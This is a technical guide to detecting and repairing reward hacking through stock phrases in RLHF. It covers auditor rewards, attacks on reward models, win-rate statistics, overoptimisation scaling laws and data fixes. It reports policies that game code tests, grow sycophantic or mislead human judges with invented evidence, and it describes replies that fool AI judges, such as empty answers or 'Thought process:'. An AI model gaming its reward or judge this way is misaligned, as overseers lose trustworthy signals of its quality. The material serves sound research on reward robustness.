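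The finished auditor then adjusts the reward during ordinary fine-tuning. The policy receives $r \cdot A^{\gamma}$, where $r$ is the reward model's score and $A$ is the auditor's estimate of the probability that the answer is genuine. With $\gamma$ at 2, an answer rated 89% likely to be genuine keeps 79% of its reward, and one rated 21% keeps 4%. Those were the auditor's average ratings for 500 good answers and 500 exploits that the reward model could barely tell apart. The formula requires positive scores, because multiplying a negative score by a fraction would raise it.

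Beigi and colleagues tested the method on three known problems. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, where lower is better.

| Training | Sycophancy rate | Mean summary length (tokens) | Code answers that game the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 53.8% | 261 | 43.7% |
| Reward model retrained with Adv-RM | 47.6% | 198 | 36.4% |
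| Reward model retrained on the hacker's answers | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
| Auditor's gated reward | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

The gated reward lowered helpfulness only slightly, with a score of 78.6 compared with 79.2 for plain PPO. The gap between the last two rows suggests that the auditor adds something beyond the hacker's examples. The hacker's habits also spread between tasks. A hacker trained only to game code tests became more sycophantic, with a sycophancy rate of 58.7% compared with 36.2% for its starting model.

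### Why these attacks can miss stock phrases

Adv-RM may steer its attacker away from stock phrases. Suppose a pleasantry raises the rescaled scores of both reward models by 0.2. With $\lambda$ at 10, adding it changes the attacker's reward by 0.2 − 10 × 0.2 = −1.8, so the attacker learns to leave it out. Reward models often share such preferences because they learn from similar data. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that Adv-RM can miss answers that all the reward models overrate, and Beigi and colleagues blame shared biases for its weaker results on sycophancy and code.

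The auditor is limited in a different way, because its examples of good answers come from the preference data. If a pleasantry is common in chosen responses, the auditor will tend to count it as a sign of quality. Beigi and colleagues note that faults in the preference data may need other remedies.

A KL-penalised policy is also unlikely to write anything like TOMPA's gibberish. On average, the gibberish scores 26 points higher than GPT-5's answers. With $\beta$ at 0.1, that lead multiplies an answer's probability by about $e^{263}$. But TOMPA's answers run to about 2,048 tokens, so for any one of them to become common, the reference model would have to give each of its tokens a probability of about 88% on average. A few endlessly repeating texts might be that predictable, but a jumble of code and foreign words won't be. Without a KL penalty, the main barrier is that the policy is unlikely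 ever to sample such text.

The over-optimised policies in the Adv-RM experiments, trained for three times as many steps as gave the best results, are more informative about phrases. They mostly failed as attacks because people usually did not find their answers worse. Bukharin and colleagues describe many of these answers as high in quality "with only minor quirks", such as excessive formatting. Phrase gaming is a quirk of this kind, so a tester looking for stock phrases may learn more by training a disposable copy of the real policy for too long, then counting phrases in its answers.

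*AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) compared an attack with what a policy found by itself. The attack targeted language models that judge whether a maths answer is correct, a verdict that can serve as a reward. It searched only strings of one to seven tokens that the judge itself would be likely to write. In 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset, at least one of these strings reversed more than 90% of the judge's correct rejections when it replaced the whole answer. Qwen3-30B accepted the single word "Okay," as a correct solution to 85% of one set of problems.

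The same strings succeeded much less often when the team added them to an intact wrong solution, a test that is closer to phrase gaming. The success rate was 58% against the most vulnerable judge, 27.5% against another, and at most 23% against the Qwen and Gemma judges.

Li and colleagues then trained a small policy on Qwen3-30B's verdicts without showing it any of the strings. In five of ten runs on one dataset, the policy learned to exploit the judge on a large scale. Across both datasets, 88% of the wrongly accepted answers were empty. The search, which was restricted to plausible text, had not covered empty answers, so it missed the exploit that the policy used most.

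### Bringing an attack closer to phrase gaming

A tester can make an attack more relevant by keeping the KL penalty and limiting the attacker to short insertions. The attacker receives an ordinary answer $y$ and writes only a short string $s$ to add to it. Its objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi}\big[r(x, y \oplus s) - r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

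where $y \oplus s$ is the answer with the string added. The reward is now the uplift, so the attacker can't gain by rewriting the rest of the answer. At the optimum, the attacker favours a string with uplift $D$ by the same factor, $e^{D/\beta}$, as fine-tuning does, so its most frequent strings are the ones most likely to spread. A judge still has to pick out the useful ones, such as a missing cooking time.

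The limit on length doesn't work without the penalty. In *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?* (2024), Raina, Liusie and Gales learned attack phrases of one to four words against AI judges. One was "outstandingly superexcellently", which is short enough to be a stock phrase but very unlikely to be written by a chatbot.

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, inserted unrelated sentences into good answers. Only 2.3% of the insertions raised the score, so a string that raises most answers' scores stands out. When the team retrained the reward model on such insertions, the share that raised the score fell to 0.03%. But attacks that swapped words for other plausible words still succeeded 97.7% of the time, down from 99.3%, although they needed more edits. A reward model trained to resist one kind of attack may remain open to another,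 so a developer who has trained one to resist gibberish should still test it with pleasantries.

### Reducing an attack to its shortest effective string

A successful attack may contain several sentences, of which only a few words matter. One way to find those words is delta debugging, a standard software engineering method that Zeller and Hildebrandt (2002) described in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*. It removes pieces of an input that crashes a program, and keeps each removal if the program still crashes. If it can't remove any large pieces, it tries smaller ones. In the original case study, it reduced 95 user actions that crashed a web browser to three.

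In *DDOR*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to find the words that make a chatbot refuse a harmless request. Their program removes whole sentences first and then single words, which keeps the text readable for as long as possible. It isolated the word "kill" in the question "How do I kill a python process running in the background?"

For a reward model, the tester checks for a minimum uplift instead of a crash. In an invented example, an attacker adds four sentences to answers about cooking, which produces a mean uplift of 0.60. The program keeps a cut if at least 80% of that uplift, or 0.48, remains.

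| Added text | Mean uplift | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Great question! Eggs are so versatile. I hope this helps! Enjoy your meal." | 0.60 | Starting point |
| "I hope this helps! Enjoy your meal." | 0.58 | Keep the cut |
| "Enjoy your meal." | 0.09 | Undo |
| "I hope this helps!" | 0.52 | Keep the cut |
| "this helps!" | 0.11 | Undo |
| "I hope" | 0.04 | Undo |
| "hope this helps!" | 0.50 | Keep the cut |
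| "hope helps!" | 0.20 | Undo |
| "hope this" | 0.06 | Undo |

The program stops at "hope this helps!" because removing any one of its words brings the uplift below 0.48. Such a string is called 1-minimal. A shorter one might still exist, but as Zeller explains in *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, finding the shortest would mean testing every possible subset of the text. Some decisions in the table are close to the 0.48 limit, so the tester should measure the final string's uplift again on fresh answers.

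One attack can contain several effective phrases. If "Great question!" and "I hope this helps!" would each produce nearly the full uplift alone, the program keeps one and discards the other. Zhou and colleagues return only one fragment per request to limit costs, and warn that it may not be the only cause. A tester can look for others by deleting the returned phrase from the original attack and running the reduction again.

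Reducing a whole answer is riskier than reducing text added to one. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018) removed the least important words, one at a time, from inputs to language classifiers. Often only a single word remained, which made no sense to people, but the classifiers were as confident as before. A reward model might likewise give a high score to a bare fragment that has no effect in a normal answer, so the tester has to put the reduced string back into ordinary answers and measure its uplift there.

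Some attacks may not shrink to a phrase. When Zhang, Huo and colleagues cut TOMPA's answers from 2,048 tokens to 1,792, the average score fell from above 30 to about 7. They cut only from the end, so a shorter string elsewhere in the text might still have earned the reward. But if full delta debugging also left a string hundreds of tokens long, the attack would have exposed a flaw in the reward model that has little to do with stock phrases.

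## Checking with win rates, and reading them beside the probes

A tester asks judges to compare the policy's answers blind with the reference model's, because phrase counts and probes don't measure whether the answers have improved. If the reward has risen but the judges still split evenly, training hasn't improved the answers in any way the judges can detect.

### Running the comparison

The tester needs prompts that neither the policy nor the reward model saw in training. The two models being compared answer each prompt once, under the same settings. The judge then sees the prompt with the two unlabelled answers and picks one or declares a tie.

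*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) found that a GPT-4 judge often favoured whichever answer came first. The judge should therefore see every pair twice, once in each order. If it picks the answer shown first both times, the pair counts as a tie. Because the two verdicts on a pair are not independent, 1,000 prompts judged in both orders count as 1,000 comparisons, not 2,000.

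An AI judge should supply none of the training reward and should preferably come from a different developer than the policy. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, had three language models judge the same answers. Mistral Large's answers beat GPT-4 Turbo's 33% of the time according to GPT-4 Turbo, 28% according to Claude 3 Opus and 46% according to Mistral Large itself. All three judges still ranked the five models in the same order, so a win rate is more reliable for comparing models under one judge than as an absolute number.

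A null test catches mistakes in the set-up. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes one that compares two samples from the same model, which have no true difference. To check win rates this way, the tester would compare two sets of answers from the reference model. A win rate far from 50% would point to a fault, such as a program that always shows one set first.

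The tester should compare several checkpoints with the reference model, because a win rate of 55% at the end of training could be the highest so far or a drop from an earlier 62%.

### How many comparisons it takes

The standard error of a win rate over $n$ comparisons is at most $\sqrt{0.25/n}$. For 1,000 comparisons that is 1.6 percentage points, so the 95% margin is about 3 points either way. Ties narrow the margin because each one counts as half a win. If 40% of the pairs are ties, the margin falls to about 2.4 points.

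*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends working out the sample size in advance from the significance level, the desired power (the chance of detecting a real effect) and the smallest effect worth detecting. For a true win rate $p$, the usual 5% level and 80% power, the number of comparisons is

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p-0.5}\right)^2$$

Distinguishing a 60% win rate from 50% takes about 190 comparisons, while 55% takes about 780 and 52% about 4,900. Small tests are therefore useful only for large effects. *SFT-TA* (2025), which sets a stricter power of 95%, calculates that 100 pairs can reliably detect a win rate of about 70%.

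These figures assume that the comparisons are independent, and in real tests they often aren't. If the prompts include five paraphrases of one question, the five results will tend to agree. *A Calibrated Instrument* handles this by resampling whole questions rather than single paraphrases. It also cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. If that held here, a stated margin of 3 points should be between 5 and 8.

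Testing many checkpoints also tends to inflate the win rate of whichever one looks best. If ten checkpoints are equally good and the tester runs 1,000 independent comparisons on each, the highest measured win rate will exceed the true one by about 2.4 points on average, by luck. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) reanalysed a public ranking of nine language models and found that three of the eight gaps between neighbours were not significant after correction for all 36 possible comparisons. A tester who picks the best checkpoint should measure its win rate again on fresh prompts.

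### The win rate that the reward predicts

A policy can beat the reference model and still have gained far more reward than its answers deserve. The Bradley-Terry formula makes this measurable. For each prompt, the tester takes the difference between the two answers' rewards, converts it to a probability, and averages over the $N$ prompts:

$$\hat W = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^{\text{policy}}) - r(x_i,y_i^{\text{ref}})\big)$$

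Suppose the policy's answers score 1.5 higher on every prompt. The reward model then predicts an 82% win rate. If blind judges prefer the policy's answers 58% of the time, that win rate corresponds to a gain of only ln(0.58/0.42), or about 0.32, leaving nearly 1.2 points of the gain unsupported.

The predicted win rate applies to annotators like those who labelled the preference data. A more careful judge may produce a different win rate, and one who sometimes clicks at random will pull it towards 50%. Such noise is common among people. Zheng and colleagues reproduce figures in which a single human annotator agreed with the majority of other annotators 65.7% of the time on one benchmark's answers, and a GPT-4 judge 69.2% of the time. A win rate modestly below the prediction may therefore reflect the judges rather than the reward model, and even a large shortfall doesn't identify the feature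 responsible.

### Rising reward and falling quality

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the classic study of how reward and quality diverge. It used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of human judges, because consulting people at every checkpoint is too expensive. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of them. They then optimised policies against the proxies and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

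The proxy reward kept climbing, while the gold reward rose, flattened and in many runs fell. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold reward followed these curves for best-of-n selection and for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

In these formulas $\beta$ is a fitted constant, unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty. The constant $\alpha$ controls the early rise and $\beta$ the later decline, and both differ between the two methods. Setting the derivatives to zero gives a peak at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ for best-of-n and at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning.

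For example, if best-of-n has $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the gold reward peaks at 1 when $d = 2$ and returns to zero when $d = 4$. The KL divergence of best-of-n is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, so the reward peaks when choosing among about 150 samples and returns to zero at about 24 million. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using runs with up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted a run with 60,000.

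Larger proxies and more preference data led to higher gold rewards that declined less. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies barely beat chance. A KL penalty worked like early stopping. It limited how far the policy moved but didn't improve the gold reward at a given distance, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Gao and colleagues also show that reward can outrun quality without any bias towards a phrase or format. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent random noise, both normally distributed. Selecting answers with high proxy scores then partly selects lucky noise. On average, the share of the proxy gain that is real is

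$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{gold})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{gold}) + \operatorname{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

With equal variances, half the gain is real. But noise of this kind can't make the gold reward fall, because a fixed share of a growing gain still grows. Noise alone could therefore explain a win rate that rises but stays below the prediction. If the win rate falls as reward climbs, that suggests the policy has moved into text where the reward model's preferences are wrong. This can happen when a pleasantry that used to accompany good answers now accompanies all of them.

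The experiment leaves out labeling errors, because the gold reward model's scores are correct by definition. If real annotators carelessly favored "I hope this helps!", the gold model would have to reward the phrase too, and the curves would not show the problem.

### What later work has changed

The same pattern appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined DPO and related methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of gold reward. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted those win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length during training did not stop over-optimisation and may have made it worse, so the win rate can still fall after one known bias is removed.

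Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. They used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. Up to constants, the achievable gain in gold reward grows as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the permitted KL divergence. In the simplest form of this rule, 500 times as much data raises the ceiling by only about 40%. The rule also suggests how far to optimise. $K$ should grow with $\log M$, so doubling the data justifies about 0.7 more units of KL divergence. The fit stayed close when the team made the labels noisy, which changed a third of them. They tested best-of-n selection and an idealised reweighting of sampled answers, and leave human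 preferences and actual policy training to future work.

Quality also doesn't always rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy that adds the same constant to every score still ranks the answers perfectly, so selecting with it does no harm. It cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which quality can also rise steadily, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. A tester therefore can't infer the whole curve from one or two checkpoints. The same paper describes a case in prompt optimisation that is similar to phrase gaming. A changed prompt raised the "rationale alignment" score from 23.1% to 80.0% by mimicking vocabulary, but the system became no more precise at identifying defects.

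An easier check uses a second reward model. Lambert's *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* describes how Anthropic split its preference data in half and trained a 52-billion-parameter preference model on each half. It then optimised a policy against one model and scored it with both. If the two scores diverge, the policy is exploiting quirks of the model it was trained against. But both halves come from the same annotators, so the check will probably miss a phrase that those annotators favour, and it can't replace an independent judge.

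### When the judge shares the bias

An AI judge may favor the same superficial features as the reward model, in which case a high win rate doesn't show that the answers are better. The best-documented example is length on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with a baseline model's. Dubois and colleagues asked the baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, to answer again either concisely or in as much detail as possible. Against its ordinary answers, the concise answers had a win rate of 22.9% and the detailed ones 64.3%.

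To correct for this, they fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. It estimates the log-odds that the evaluated model wins as

$$\theta + \phi \tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta L}{s}\right) + \psi\,\gamma_x$$

where $\theta$ represents the model's general quality relative to the baseline, $\Delta L$ is the difference in length, $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference, and $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the instruction. Setting the length term to zero gives an estimate of the win rate if both answers had been equally long. The range for GPT-4 Turbo shrank to between 41.9% and 51.6%, and the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote on anonymous answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

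Length-controlled win rates do not fully correct for the effect of length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) raised one model's length-controlled win rate from 23% to 29% just by requesting different lengths.

Dubois and colleagues note that the regression can include other features, so a tester could add a term $\omega\,\Delta h$ for a phrase. $\Delta h$ would be 1 if only the policy's answer has the phrase, −1 if only the reference model's has it, and 0 otherwise. This works best when the phrase appears in only some of the policy's answers. If it appears in nearly all of them and almost none of the reference model's, $\Delta h$ is almost always 1 and the regression can't reliably separate the phrase's effect from the policy's general quality.

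When a feature appears mostly in bad answers, the regression can attribute their losses to that feature instead of their quality. Dubois and colleagues cut a model's poor answers to a few characters, and its win rate rose from 3.7% without length control to 25.9% with it, because the regression attributed the losses to shortness. Penalising large values of $\phi$ reduced the corrected figure to 12.2%. If a policy uses a phrase mainly in weak answers, correcting for that phrase could inflate the policy's win rate in the same way.

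Zheng and colleagues submitted "null models" that give the same irrelevant reply to every instruction. Their best reply, designed to confuse the judge about what it was comparing, reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 57.5% for the best verified real model. The same approach scored 83.0 on the Arena-Hard-Auto benchmark and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench.

Two defences failed. One kept the judge's real instructions secret and released only paraphrases, but replies optimised on the paraphrases still had a 92.1% win rate with a Llama 3 judge. The other, a filter for improbable text, missed a simpler version of the reply that had a 76.8% win rate. Ordinary self-praise, such as claiming to deserve a high rating, won less than 1% of comparisons. A policy in normal training is unlikely to find the elaborate reply by chance, so the result is weak evidence about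 pleasantries. Testers should still read some of the winning answers before believing a surprising win rate.

Plainer phrases can fool a judge that checks answers against a reference solution. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025, *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*) noticed this when a training run collapsed. The policy had stopped solving problems and was writing only openers such as "Thought process:", which its judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted as correct. The team then tested ten such replies, including a single colon and a blank space, on various judges using five sets of questions. The table gives the share each judge accepted.

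| Judge | Average over replies and question sets | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| GPT-o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Master-RM-7B (the team's repaired judge) | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Within the Qwen family, models with 32 and 72 billion parameters accepted more empty replies than those with 7 to 14 billion, which combined good judgement with low error rates. Asking the judge to reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts lowered the average error rate for Qwen2.5-72B to 50.9% but raised it for Qwen2.5-7B from 12.6% to 40.4%.

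Two remedies helped more. The first was to train a judge, Master-RM-7B, on 160,000 ordinary examples plus the first sentences of 20,000 model answers, labelled as wrong. It rejected nearly all the empty replies and agreed with people about as well as GPT-4o did. The second was to remove the question from the judge's prompt. On school arithmetic, this cut the rate at which Qwen2.5-72B accepted empty replies from 87.6% to zero. On general reasoning questions, where a judge often needs the question, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

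In these tests the phrase replaced the whole answer, and the judge gave a pass or a fail. A judge comparing two full answers does a different task, and current models may do better than the ones tested. It is safest to test the judge in use on the counterfactual pairs from the uplift test. If it picks the version with the phrase much more often than people do, the win rate it gives a policy that uses the phrase is too high.

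### When people are persuaded

Human judges have weaknesses too. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave 35 people three minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long passage, and gave ten students ten minutes to judge each computer program. The researchers knew which answers were correct, so they could measure approval separately from correctness. RLHF raised approval in all three experiments and barely changed correctness.

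| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, specialised reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers and supported them with selective or invented evidence. Their faulty programs often passed the few tests that the judges wrote. None of this depended on a stock phrase, but a phrase that conveys confidence or authority could mislead a hurried reader in the same way.

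Researchers who later inspected the code found that the training had left little room for real improvement. In the question-answering experiments, the reward model never received the passage, and the policy received an extract too short to contain the information needed for 86 to 89% of the questions. The researchers repeated the experiment with the general reward model, gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer policy that could fit it, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose to more than 70%, and the misleading pattern disappeared.

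When they again withheld the full passage from both models but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as reward rose. They did not repeat the human judging or rerun the other two experiments, although they found that about a third of the prompts in the programming task had also been cut off. Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information on purpose, to imitate judges who can't check long documents.

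The human results still show that people accept more wrong answers from a policy that has learned to sound right. They are weak evidence about how often ordinary training produces such a policy, because the policy in this study had little else to learn. The practical lesson for testers is to give judges the source material and enough time, and to measure correctness separately wherever a program or an expert can check it.

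Ordinary users can also favour a model that careful readers distrust. Lambert recounts how OpenAI released a GPT-4o update in April 2025 that validated almost anything users said, then withdrew it three days later. Offline benchmarks had looked good, and users in a live comparison had preferred the update, though expert testers said it "felt off". In the same month, Meta entered a special version of Llama 4 in Chatbot Arena that wrote long, enthusiastic answers full of emoji. It ranked second, but the released version later ranked far lower. The votes, like Meta's live test of heart reactions, measured what people liked at that moment.

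### Deleting the phrase and comparing again

Even a sound win rate reflects everything that changed during training, so a policy that has become more accurate can win 60% of comparisons while ending every answer with the same pleasantry. Hahm and colleagues' policy similarly improved while using the word "AI" more widely. To separate the phrase's effect from that of the improvement, the tester deletes the phrase from the policy's answers and reruns the comparison.

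The edited answers go into two blind tests. One compares each edited answer with its original, which measures how much the phrase affects the judge's preference where the policy uses it. The other compares the edited answers with the reference model's, after deleting the phrase from those too. If the policy won 60% before the deletion and still wins 60%, its advantage doesn't depend on the phrase. If the win rate drops to 51%, the advantage came mostly from the phrase, and the tester should repeat the test with human judges because an AI judge may share the reward model's bias toward it. The tester should use the same prompts and judge before and after the deletion, so that differences between prompts largely cancel out.

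A program can delete a closing line cleanly, but a metaphor about goblins needs rewriting, which risks unintended changes. The tester should also keep phrases that carry information, such as advice to call a doctor.

Comparing single pairs of answers can't detect annoyance that builds up as a phrase recurs across answers. If a model uses the phrase in 1% of its answers, a person who reads ten of them has about a 10% chance of seeing it. If the model uses it in 60%, they see it about six times. To measure the effect, the tester can show judges ten of the policy's answers beside the same ten with the phrase deleted, and ask which set they would rather have received. This method needs a lot of data, because a thousand answers make only 100 sets, which gives a 95% margin of error of about 10 points.

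### Reading the three measurements together

The table applies when the policy's reward has risen and the tester trusts the judge. Excess uplift is the part of a phrase's uplift that readers' preferences don't justify.

| Use of the phrase | Excess uplift | Win rate against the reference model | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | Positive | About 50% or lower | Phrase gaming, with no overall gain in quality |
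| Rising | Positive | Clearly above 50% | Phrase gaming alongside a real gain; delete the phrase and compare again |
| Rising | None | Clearly above 50% | The phrase probably accompanies better answers |
| Rising | None | About 50% or lower | Something else is earning the reward; search for it |
| Steady | Positive | Any | A flaw that the policy has not exploited so far |
| Steady | None | About 50% or lower | Over-optimisation through another feature, such as length |
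| Falling | Negative | Any | Training may be suppressing a useful phrase; read the answers that lost it |

The entries "none" and "about 50%" depend on the sample size. A test with 200 comparisons can easily miss a true win rate of 54%, so the tester should record the confidence interval beside each entry.

### An audit from first count to verdict

In this invented audit, a company has fine-tuned an assistant that gives household advice, with a KL penalty weight of 0.1. The tester runs the reference model and the final policy on 2,000 held-out prompts. "I hope this helps" appears in 40 of the reference model's answers (2%) and 900 of the final policy's (45%). The log-odds ratio is 3.68, which is about a 40-fold increase in the odds, and $z$ is 22. The phrase appears in answers on every topic, from boiling eggs to blocked drains.

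Next, the tester adds the phrase to 400 reference answers that lack it. The mean uplift is 0.42, with a standard error of 0.05. A neutral sentence of the same length adds 0.05. People vote blind on the same 400 pairs and choose the version with the phrase 49% of the time, so an uplift of −0.04 would match their preference. The excess uplift is therefore 0.46, about four standard errors above zero. An uplift of 0.42 would put the phrase in 58% of answers at the optimum, enough to explain the observed 45%.

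An AI judge from another developer then compares three checkpoints with the reference model on all 2,000 prompts, seeing each pair of responses in both orders. About 30% of the pairs are ties, so the margin of error on each win rate is a little under 2 percentage points.

| Training step | Mean reward gain | Predicted win rate | Judged win rate | Answers with the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.5 | 60% | 56% | 6% |
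| 400 | 0.9 | 68% | 58% | 18% |
| 800 | 1.3 | 75% | 57% | 45% |

People judge 400 of the final pairs and give the policy a 55% win rate, with a margin of error of 4 points, which agrees with the AI judge. The policy has improved on the reference model, but the improvement stopped around step 400. Between steps 400 and 800, the reward model predicted a further rise of 7 points, but the judged win rate fell by 1 point. Sampling error is too small to hide a 7-point rise.

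The share of answers containing the phrase grew by 43 percentage points, and each use adds about 0.42 to the reward, so the phrase contributed roughly 0.18 of the 1.3-point reward gain. A win rate of 57% corresponds to a gain of only about 0.3. The phrase accounts for less than a fifth of the remaining 1.0 or so. The rest may come from noise, length or other phrases, so the tester goes back to the n-gram ranking and searches the reward model again.

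Deleting the phrase from the 900 answers leaves the policy's win rate against the reference model at 57%. When judges compare the edited answers with the originals, they call most pairs ties and give the edited versions a 52% win rate, with a margin of error of 1.5 points. The tester then groups the 2,000 answers into 200 sets of ten. People prefer the sets without the phrase 68% of the time, with a margin of error of about 6 points.

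The tester concludes that the policy is gaming the reward model with the phrase, although the same training run also made the assistant better. The reward model overvalues the phrase, and the policy has learned to use it. Readers gain nothing from the phrase in a single answer and dislike seeing it repeated across ten. The checkpoint from step 400 is probably the better choice for release, since judges rate its answers about as highly and it uses the phrase less than half as often. The tester confirms that checkpoint's win rate on fresh prompts before recommending it.

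## Repairing the reward and the trained model

A developer who has found phrase gaming can change the preference data, edit the trained reward model, adjust the reward during fine-tuning, or work on the trained policy. Changing the data addresses the cause most directly but usually requires training a new reward model. Repairs at later stages tend to take less work but leave more of the cause in place.

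### Changing the preference data

The crudest repair is to delete every pair that contains the phrase. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, removed all pairs in which either response contained the string "confidence". Deletion loses whatever else the reward model could learn from those pairs, and it doesn't guarantee that the model will score the phrase neutrally, as Zhang and colleagues found with bold type.

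Rebalancing keeps the existing pairs and adds others in which the response with the phrase loses. If responses with the phrase win 62 of 100 mixed pairs, adding 24 losses lowers their win rate to 50%. This produces an uplift of zero only if responses with and without the phrase are otherwise equal. If the phrase tends to accompany better answers, a 50% win rate trains the reward model to penalise it.

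Counterfactual pairs avoid this problem because both versions contain the same answer. The developer adds the phrase to one version and labels the pair with $J$, the share of readers who choose that version. As with Anthropic's soft labels, training then moves the uplift towards $\ln\big(J/(1-J)\big)$, the value that matches the readers' votes. A pleasantry that readers don't care about gets a tie label of 0.5, which pulls its uplift to zero. A useful phrase gets a higher label and keeps some of its reward.

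Bharadwaj and colleagues trained reward models against features such as jargon. They took training pairs in which neither response had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response, and fine-tuned the reward models to keep preferring the chosen one. Disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, and average accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed. But because the added feature is always in the rejected response, training can push its score too low. Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists, which the original reward models had favored about as much as people did. It also rose for sycophancy, which they had favored less than people did.

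### Data repairs that need no named phrase

*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) rebalances a whole dataset without knowing which features are at fault. It pairs each prompt with its own two responses and four from two other prompts, which makes 14 new comparisons. In eight of these, an on-topic response beats an off-topic one. The other six compare two off-topic responses and count as ties. If the prompt is about eggs, a tax answer that ends with "I hope this helps!" loses to a plain answer about eggs and ties with another off-topic answer that lacks the phrase.

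To test the method, the team added "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 10% of chosen responses. If no other response has the phrase, its win rate in the original data is 100% across pairs where only one response contains it. In the new comparisons, the phrase appears in winning and losing responses equally often, which lowers its overall win rate to about 56% before any filtering. The team then added the phrase to between 5% and 50% of a policy's answers and had each reward model pick the best of 8 or 64. RRM picked answers with the phrase less often than the standard reward model did.

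The full dataset grew from 700,000 comparisons to 2.4 million, even after the team dropped new ones that the original reward model already judged nearly correctly. The reward model's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%, but its accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. A policy trained with DPO on the new reward model's labels had a length-controlled win rate of 52.5% on AlpacaEval, compared with 33.5% for a policy trained on the original model's labels. The raw win rate rose only from 41.1% to 43.3%, so the main improvement was that the policy's answers were 29% shorter and won about as often.

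*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) contrasts RRM, which weakens the influence of superficial features, with methods that strengthen the influence of real quality. Its example of such a method is Crome, from *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025). In Crome, a language model rewrites an answer to make it better or worse in one respect, such as factual accuracy, and the reward model learns to rank the two versions. Crome also pairs answers with an unrelated question and labels them as ties. It raised average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4 points.

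These broad methods, like retraining on an attacker's answers, can reduce biases that nobody has identified. When the developer already knows which phrase is the problem, counterfactual pairs are more direct and need far less data.

### Editing a finished reward model

Many reward models compute the score as a weighted sum, $r = w^{\top}h + b$, where $h$ is the model's final internal representation of the answer. If a phrase shifts $h$ mainly along one direction $p$, a vector of length 1, the developer can remove that component before scoring:

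$$h' = h - (p^{\top}h)\,p$$

Suppose a reward model represents each response as two numbers, each with a weight of 1. Adding a pleasantry raises the first number by 0.1 and the second by 0.4, so the reward rises by 0.5. Removing the second number's direction cuts that increase to 0.1, but it also erases anything else that number recorded, such as whether the answer is complete.

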